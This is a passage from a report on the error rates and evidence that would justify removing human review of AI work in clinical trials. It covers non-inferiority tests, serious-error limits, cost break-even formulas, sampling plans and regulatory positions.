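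The distinction BIO asked for matters in a dose-finding trial. If a model suggests the next dose to a safety committee that studies the data independently, its influence may be fairly low. If the model sets the dose, its influence is high, and an error could harm the next participant before anyone notices. If a committee approves every suggestion without examining the data, the model effectively sets the dose while appearing only to suggest it. A useful definition would therefore have to cover what the committee does as well as who signs the decision.

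The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy was concerned that the planned three to six months seemed short for the pilot. Early trials are also small. If a model made one safety decision for each of 40 participants and none was seriously wrong, the true rate of serious errors could still be almost 9%. The pilot could show whether AI fits into the work of an early trial, but it would be unlikely to show that the AI is safe without review.

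PhRMA asked the FDA to hold its own AI to the same standard. If the agency uses AI in the pilot, PhRMA wants it to document the tools' credibility, control changes to them, and have a person review their output before it influences a regulatory decision. These conditions would presumably apply to Elsa, the FDA's existing assistant, if reviewers used it for the pilot.

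## What level of reliability would justify removing human review?

No single error rate would justify removing human review from every task, because a wrong eligibility decision does far more harm than a misspelled author name. For a given task, a sponsor could require the AI to do no worse than the people it replaces, or set an absolute limit on serious errors. The sponsor could also remove review where it costs more than it saves, or where the remaining errors are too few to change the trial's conclusion. These four standards allow different error rates, and it is much harder to prove that an AI meets some of them than others.

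### No worse than people

Clinical researchers already have a method for this comparison, the non-inferiority test. The sponsor measures how often its staff and the AI are wrong on the same items. The AI passes if, after allowing for statistical uncertainty, its error rate exceeds the staff's by less than a margin fixed in advance. AIM-NASH, the liver biopsy tool, passed a test of this kind.

Suppose staff get 2% of values wrong and the sponsor chooses a margin of half a percentage point. If the AI is really as good as the staff, and their errors are unrelated, the approximate number of values needed for a 90% chance of passing is:

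n = 10.5 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / margin²

With *p* = 0.02 and a margin of 0.005, *n* is about 16,000. Halving the margin quadruples it.

A margin that is reasonable for all errors can be far too wide for serious ones. If staff make a serious error in one value per 1,000, an AI that made nearly six per 1,000 would still have an error rate within half a percentage point of theirs. Serious errors need their own margin, and testing against a margin of 0.05 percentage points would require about 84,000 values.

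The standard can also slip over time. If each new model's error rate only has to be within half a percentage point of the previous model's, four replacements could add two percentage points. The sponsor can prevent this by comparing every new model with the original human process.

Researchers who use AI to label data have developed similar tests. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model matches the others about as well as that person does. Because the model is cheaper, it can do slightly worse than the person and still pass. Under this test, replacing human annotators is justified if the model passes at least half of these comparisons.

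*AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to projects in which different people label different items. In its experiments with 18 models and 20 datasets, the models passed in about half of the set-ups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

That is enough to tell whether a model labels items like a typical person, but not to learn anything about an error that occurs once in 1,000 items. Both tests also measure agreement with people, so a model that makes the same mistakes as people will score well. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) objects to the common practice of relying on AI ratings alone once they pass an agreement threshold. It recommends that a model rate every item and people rate a planned sample, with the human ratings as the quantity of interest. Human review would continue indefinitely under that approach,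 but on fewer items.

### A limit on serious errors

A sponsor can set an absolute limit on the error rate by deciding how much risk of harm it will accept. Suppose a trial involves 500 eligibility decisions, and the sponsor wants at most a 5% chance that any of them is seriously wrong. The rate of serious errors then has to be below about 1 in 10,000 (0.05 / 500).

Trials already use absolute limits on data errors, but these usually count errors of every kind. Embleton-Thirsk, Deane and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial*, call 0.5% a common threshold in company-sponsored trials. ICON6 was an academic trial of the drug cediranib in recurrent ovarian cancer. AstraZeneca wanted to use its positive results to apply for a licence, so the trial team went back and compared the most important database entries with the paper forms. They found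 36 errors in 7,686 values (0.47%), just under the threshold.

But 30 of those 36 errors were in reports of serious adverse events, about one for every 19 events. Ten concerned what doctors did with the trial treatment after the event, and eight concerned whether the treatment had caused it. None affected the urgent reports that go to regulators. Still, the error rate in the safety reports was much higher than the average across all the key data suggested.

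The sponsor's choice of limit is partly a value judgement, because no calculation can show that a 5% chance of a serious error is acceptable and 10% is not. *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture* describes an American research network whose sites asked for a fixed acceptance criterion. The researchers thought it premature to set one without evidence, so they instead looked for sites whose error rates differed markedly from the rest.

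Other safeguards can make a strict limit easier to meet. If a fixed rule that checks kidney results blocks nine out of ten of the model's dangerous enrolments, the model can have a serious-error rate of 1 in 1,000 and the final rate will still be 1 in 10,000. The sponsor would have to measure how often the rule blocks the model's own errors, since the rule may miss the same unusual patients as the model.

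### Review only where it pays

Reviewing an item is worth the money if:

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of review

In an invented example, review costs $2 per item, reviewers catch 60% of errors, and each uncaught error costs $10,000. The break-even error rate is then 2 / (0.6 × 10,000), or 1 error in 3,000 items. Below that rate, review costs more than it saves. The break-even rate is inversely proportional to the loss per error, so a loss ten times as large would lower it to 1 in 30,000.

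| Loss per error | Break-even error rate |
| --- | --- |
| $100 | 1 in 30 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 300 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 1 in 300,000 |

A sponsor can apply the formula separately to items the system flags and items it doesn't. In the invented example at the start of this report, the system flagged 600 blood pressure values, of which 70 were wrong (about 1 in 9). Of the 9,400 it didn't flag, 30 were wrong (about 1 in 313). If each error costs $1,000, the flagged values are well worth checking, but the others fall just short of justifying the cost of review. If each error costs $10,000, both groups are worth checking.

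Reviewers also change some correct values to incorrect ones. If they do this to one correct value in 1,000, as assumed in the earlier table on human review, and those errors cost as much as the AI's, the break-even rate for a $10,000 loss rises from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 500.

Under this formula, if reviewers catch only 30% of errors, the break-even rate doubles to 1 in 1,500, so careless reviewing strengthens the case for dropping review. Before dropping it, the sponsor should find out whether better reviewing would be worth paying for.

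An average loss can also mislead. A mean of $10,000 per error could come from 999 harmless errors and one that costs $10 million. Reviewers may be more or less likely to catch the costly error than the harmless ones.

The biggest weakness of the cost standard is that the sponsor pays for review while participants and future patients bear much of the loss from errors. A sponsor that counts only its own costs will stop reviewing too early. The cost standard therefore best suits errors that mainly waste time and money, such as a misfiled document.

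### Errors too few to change the conclusion

Some errors make no difference to what a trial finds. Suppose 30% of the placebo group and 20% of the drug group go to hospital, and a model reads the records to decide who did. It has 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity in both groups. It will record:

placebo: 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 29.9%

drug: 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 20.6%

The true difference of 10 percentage points appears as 9.3. To keep 90% power, the trial needs about 453 people per group instead of 389, or 17% more. Without the extra people, power falls to about 85%. A sponsor might reasonably accept that to avoid having people read every record.

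The same model would be much more damaging if the outcome were rare. If the true rates were 3% and 2%, the model would raise about two false alarms for every three real events in the placebo group and about one for every real event in the drug group. The trial would need almost twice as many participants.

Garza and colleagues conclude that published human error rates are high enough that some studies need at least 20% more participants, and that these errors can make an effective drug look ineffective.

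In the ICON6 cancer trial, correcting errors in the data did not change the hazard ratio. A contractor's staff spent 594 working days at 63 hospitals comparing the trial's forms with patients' records, and raised 3,253 queries. After the corrections, the hazard ratio was still 0.57, meaning that at any given time, patients on the drug were progressing or dying at a rate 43% lower than those on placebo. Embleton-Thirsk and colleagues concluded that so much retrospective checking was hard to justify. Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues made a similar comparison in another cancer trial in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (2012). They noted that there was no empirical evidence that full checking would affect a trial's estimate of how well a treatment works.

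However, the checking increased the number of side effects recorded in ICON6, mostly by small amounts but more noticeably for high blood pressure. A sponsor that judged the errors only by their effect on the main result would have considered them harmless.

#### When errors differ between the groups

These calculations assume that the model errs equally often in both groups. Suppose the drug does nothing and 20% of each group go to hospital, but the model's specificity is 98% in the drug group and 93% in the placebo group. The model then records hospitalisation rates of 20.6% for the drug and 24.6% for placebo. With 453 people per group, the chance of a statistically significant result in favour of this useless drug is about 30%, when it should be 2.5%. Recruiting more people makes this false result more likely.

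This could happen if a drug's side effects lead to more hospital visits and longer notes, or if one group's records come from different clinics. Hiding the treatment assignment from the model helps, but the notes may still differ. The conclusion standard therefore requires evidence that errors are both rare and balanced between the groups.

### How many clean cases would prove it

A sponsor also has to show that the system meets whichever standard it chooses. If a system errs at rate *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for *p*, which gives the 95% upper limit:

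*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety teams use it to limit the possible risk of a side effect that nobody had in the trials. (The limit is one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, the kind used earlier in this report, is closer to 3.7/*n*.)

Showing that an error rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 cases without an error. With one error, the sponsor needs about 4,700 cases, and with two, about 6,300. The system's true error rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 3,000 would get through 3,000 cases without an error only 37% of the time.

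A small sample with no errors is weak evidence of a low error rate. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), two experts checked 24 randomly chosen items from a reference standard that a language model had helped to create. They confirmed all of them, but the true error rate could still be almost 12%. The experts also confirmed 35 of the 40 items about which the model was least confident. The paper estimates that the reference standard is about as accurate as one made entirely by two people working independently, but the 24-item sample is too small to establish that.

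Here is what the examples above would take to prove.

| Standard | Limit in the example | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No worse than people | Within half a point of a 2% human error rate | About 16,000 values, done by both staff and AI |
| Serious errors | Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 cases with no serious error |
| Cost | Below 1 in 3,000 | About 9,000 values with no error |
| Conclusion | At least 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity | 59 real events, all found, and 149 non-events with no false alarm |

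The conclusion standard looks by far the easiest to meet, but its row leaves out whether error rates are balanced between groups. Showing that specificity differs by less than one percentage point between groups would take about 4,100 people without the event in each, more than most trials enrol.

Clustered errors raise all of these numbers. If each clinic note supplies 20 values and errors in the same note have a correlation of 0.1, the approximation given earlier means the sponsor needs 2.9 times as many values, so 3,000 becomes about 8,700. If one misreading always makes every value in the note wrong, the sponsor needs 3,000 notes, or 60,000 values. The people checking the test cases also miss errors. If they catch only 60%, finding no errors in 3,000 values supports an upper limit of 1 in 600 on the error rate, and supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 5,000 values.

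A single trial is usually too small to justify removing human review. The blood-pressure trial has 10,000 values, so under the cost standard the sponsor would check 9,000 of them to avoid checking the last 1,000. To make the test worthwhile, the sponsor has to combine evidence from many trials or plan to use the system in many more. Either approach works only if the model version, prompts and documents stay similar, so frequent updates make autonomous use more expensive to justify.

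### Should AI have to meet a stricter limit than people?

One argument for a stricter limit is that AI repeats its mistakes. Faisal Khan, who heads AI and analytics at Novo Nordisk, said that image-analysis software makes consistent errors, while people make inconsistent ones (Borfitz, *Data is Both the Fuel and Downfall of AI in Drug Development*, 2026). Two executives at Medable, which sells AI agents for trials, warn in *Setting the Limits of Autonomy with Autonomous Agents for Clinical Research* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2025) that an agent could repeat an error across thousands of processes in milliseconds.

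Average error rates don't show the risk of an AI system damaging many trials at once. A sponsor with 50 trials might have staff who get 1% of values wrong every year, in no particular pattern. An AI system might make almost no errors in most years, but have a 1 in 20 chance each year of an update that makes it get 10% of values wrong in every trial. Its long-run error rate would be about 0.5%, half the staff's rate, but the sponsor could still sensibly prefer the staff because one bad update could damage all 50 trials.

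Consistent errors are easier to repair, however. When auditors in the American research network found a systematic error, they traced its cause and corrected similar cases throughout the database. A sponsor could do the same if it kept every AI output with its source and model version. That would correct a wrongly recorded blood pressure, but it wouldn't help someone who had already received the wrong dose.

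Agents can also build on their own mistakes. Mukherjee (2026), in *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, describes a chemistry agent that made a small error and kept working. The question for drug companies, Mukherjee writes, is what happens when a wrong answer becomes the basis for the next decision. A sponsor therefore needs to test an agent on the whole chain of steps and measure how errors affect the final result.

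Another argument is that models change, sometimes without the sponsor knowing, and a vendor's update can make earlier test results irrelevant. Performance can also worsen while the model stays the same. Khan told the conference about a tool for predicting how trials would go, which became useless when the pandemic changed how patients enrolled. Khan said very few people in the field check a model for such drift after launch.

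The EU's draft Annex 22, which covers drug manufacturing, is meant to control both problems. It requires companies to consider retesting after any change to the model, the system or the process, and to justify any decision not to retest. Companies should also monitor whether new inputs still resemble those the model was tested on. A sponsor that adopted these rules for a trial would need a vendor willing to announce every update.

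Accountability is a weaker argument for demanding a lower error rate. A coordinator who makes a mistake can explain it, but when an AI makes one, the sponsor, the software vendor and the model developer can each blame the others. The sponsor remains legally responsible, however. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer over quality failures that came from relying on AI-generated documents, according to the law firm Dechert. Unclear accountability is a good reason to name a responsible person and write better contracts, but it isn't obviously a reason to require fewer errors.

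#### The cost of waiting

But delay and human error also harm patients. At a November 2025 workshop held by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) on autonomous AI for treating high blood pressure and mental illness, participants argued strongly for comparing AI with the care people actually get, which may be poor or unavailable. Only about one in four American adults with high blood pressure has it under control. Workshop participants also noted that people expect self-driving cars to be nearly perfect, not just better than human drivers, and that AI in healthcare may face the same expectation.

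Workshop participants did not agree on how much evidence to require. Some stressed that high standards could deny care to people with no alternative, while others pointed out that confidence is difficult to build without agreed minimums.

This reply is less persuasive for trials than for ordinary care, because a patient without a doctor may have to choose between AI and nothing, while a sponsor can usually pay someone to check a blood pressure. It is more persuasive where people would never do the work, such as searching every chart in a hospital for eligible patients, or where checking delays a useful drug. The extra visits for ICON6 took seven months. If a check of that length delayed a drug that prevents 20 deaths a month, 140 more people would die, so the check would be worthwhile only if the errors it corrected were very serious.

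A stricter limit makes sense where one fault could affect many participants before anyone could undo it. Matching human performance is probably enough where the sponsor would notice a fault quickly and could correct the data afterwards.

### Removing review in stages

Before removing any human review, a sponsor can begin with silent parallel running, in which staff work as usual and the AI does the same work, but staff don't see or use its answers. An independent reviewer settles the disagreements and also checks a sample of the agreements, since staff and the AI may both be wrong. This gives the sponsor error rates for both its staff and the AI on the sponsor's own documents. It puts no participant at extra risk, and automation bias can't affect the staff's answers. But it saves no work, so sponsors will be tempted to end it early.

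#### Automating the confident items

In the next stage, the AI's answers are used without human review where it is reliable, and people handle the rest. This requires a good way to tell which answers are reliable, and a model's own confidence is often a poor guide.

In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative at Bristol Myers Squibb, using the records of 136 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Patients often receive a series of drug combinations, and GPT-5-mini had to decide at each change whether the patient had started a new line of therapy. Trials often use the number of previous lines to decide who is eligible or to build a comparison group.

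The model disagreed with clinicians on 56 of 780 decisions (7%), and its errors were concentrated in certain types of cases. Switches to a different class of drug made up 63% of the decisions but only 5% of the errors. Decisions involving stem-cell transplants made up 9% of the total but 34% of the errors, because the records often don't show whether the transplant was part of the original plan or a response to a relapse.

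Asked for its confidence, the model gave 96% of its decisions at least 8 out of 10, which did little to separate good answers from bad ones. Oni and colleagues instead estimated the chance of an error from how often clinicians had overturned similar decisions:

chance of error = (*e* + 4π) / (*n* + 4)

Here *n* is the number of similar decisions that clinicians have checked, *e* is the number they overturned, and π is a starting estimate of the error rate, based on how consistently clinicians decide that type of case. If π is 10% and clinicians have overturned one of 20 similar decisions, the estimated error rate is 1.4 / 24, or 5.8%. If a patient has five such decisions, the chance that all five are correct is 74% (0.942⁵). Clinicians first review the patients whose decisions are least likely to be all correct, and each batch of reviews updates the estimates.

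The simulations measured how many patients clinicians had to review before no more than 5% of the whole group had an uncorrected error.

| How the system chose patients for review | Share reviewed |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 81.9% |
| Lowest model confidence first | 62.2% |
| Lowest estimated chance of being correct first | 44.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of which were wrong | 29.8% |

In real use, the team wouldn't know when the error rate had reached 5%, so it would have to rely on the method's estimate. That estimate was cautious, reaching 5% only after clinicians had reviewed a median of 56% of patients, when the actual error rate was 2.1%. Stopping at that point never left more than 5% wrong in any simulation. The practical saving is therefore closer to 44% of the work than 55%. The simulations all drew on the same 136 patients and treated the clinicians' decisions as correct. Oni and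 colleagues also don't derive the 5% target from any of the four standards, so a sponsor would need to do that for its own trial.

#### Sampling, and a rule for going back

Once most items go through unchecked, the sponsor needs a rule for restoring full review. Factories have used such rules for decades. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes one by the engineer H. F. Dodge. An inspector checks every item until a set number in a row are good, then checks only a fixed fraction. As soon as the inspector finds a defect in the sample, he or she returns to checking every item.

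Suppose a sponsor requires 300 correct values in a row before it switches to a 5% sample. If errors are independent and reviewers catch every error they see, the plan gives these long-run averages:

| AI's error rate | Share of values checked | Error rate after review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 7% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 52% | 0.48% |
| 2% | 96% | 0.08% |

Under the plan, checking automatically increases when the AI gets worse, and the error rate after review never averages more than about 0.5%, whatever the AI's own error rate. This protection depends on attentive reviewers. If they catch only 60% of errors, they will often mistake a bad run for a clean one, and an AI with a 2% error rate will leave about 1.2% of values wrong after review instead of 0.08%.

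The plan is also too weak to check for rare serious errors, because 300 correct values in a row show only that the error rate is probably below 1%. The plan suits routine values once the sponsor has shown that serious errors are rare enough.

*MIL-STD-1916*, an American military standard, requires inspectors to return to full inspection after production stops for more than three working days, or when conditions are no longer stable. In a trial, an updated model, a new form or a new hospital could likewise trigger a return to full review. If the sample contains a critical defect, inspectors must also check everything produced since the last good unit they inspected. A trial team that found a serious error would likewise need to go back through the unchecked values. *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* covers what to do when a second inspector finds a defect that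 the first one passed, which provides a way to monitor the reviewers as well.

The people who check the sample need to know the subject. Khan said developers have greatly reduced hallucinations, but the remaining ones are harder for non-experts to detect. For example, Khan said, an incorrect explanation of how the pancreas releases insulin would convince most people, but specialists would know it was wrong.

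### Who would remove review, and where?

FDA officials said at a workshop that AI models may run without any human involvement in some limited contexts of use, according to Pink Sheet's *AI In Drug Development*. The draft guidance that the agency published later doesn't list any such uses.

Sponsors seem to want autonomy mainly for administrative work. An unnamed AI executive at one of the ten largest drug companies, quoted in the Medable article, said, "We wouldn't go fully autonomous in clinical trials". The executive expected key safety activities to need a person for the foreseeable future, but thought some administrative tasks could run without one. The executive's company had started with agents that upload documents. Medable's executives would keep human approval for reports of serious adverse events, regulatory submissions and protocol changes.

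Khan's position is closer to flagged review. Khan worries less about a model being right every time than about knowing when it is right. The measured error rate for confident answers therefore matters more than overall accuracy, as in the Bristol Myers Squibb study.

The experts at the Duke Clinical Research Institute meeting also wanted the amount of checking to depend on the risk. They would accept light checks for drafting and summarising, but wanted rigorous validation for AI that determines endpoints or affects decisions about patients. They complained that companies over-test low-risk tools because they don't separate these tools from high-risk ones. But the earlier examples of missing side effects show that a summary is low-risk only if nobody relies on it to decide whether a drug is safe.

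European regulators may still drop their proposed ban on language models in critical manufacturing uses. Annex 22, which will settle the question, is due in early 2027, later than the agency expected in February, according to minutes of a June 2026 meeting (EMA, 2026). The minutes also mention planned guidance on AI in clinical development, with a workshop in early 2027, and a new annex on computer systems in trials, with a mature draft due in late 2026. Until regulators publish something more specific, sponsors will have to propose and defend their own limits.
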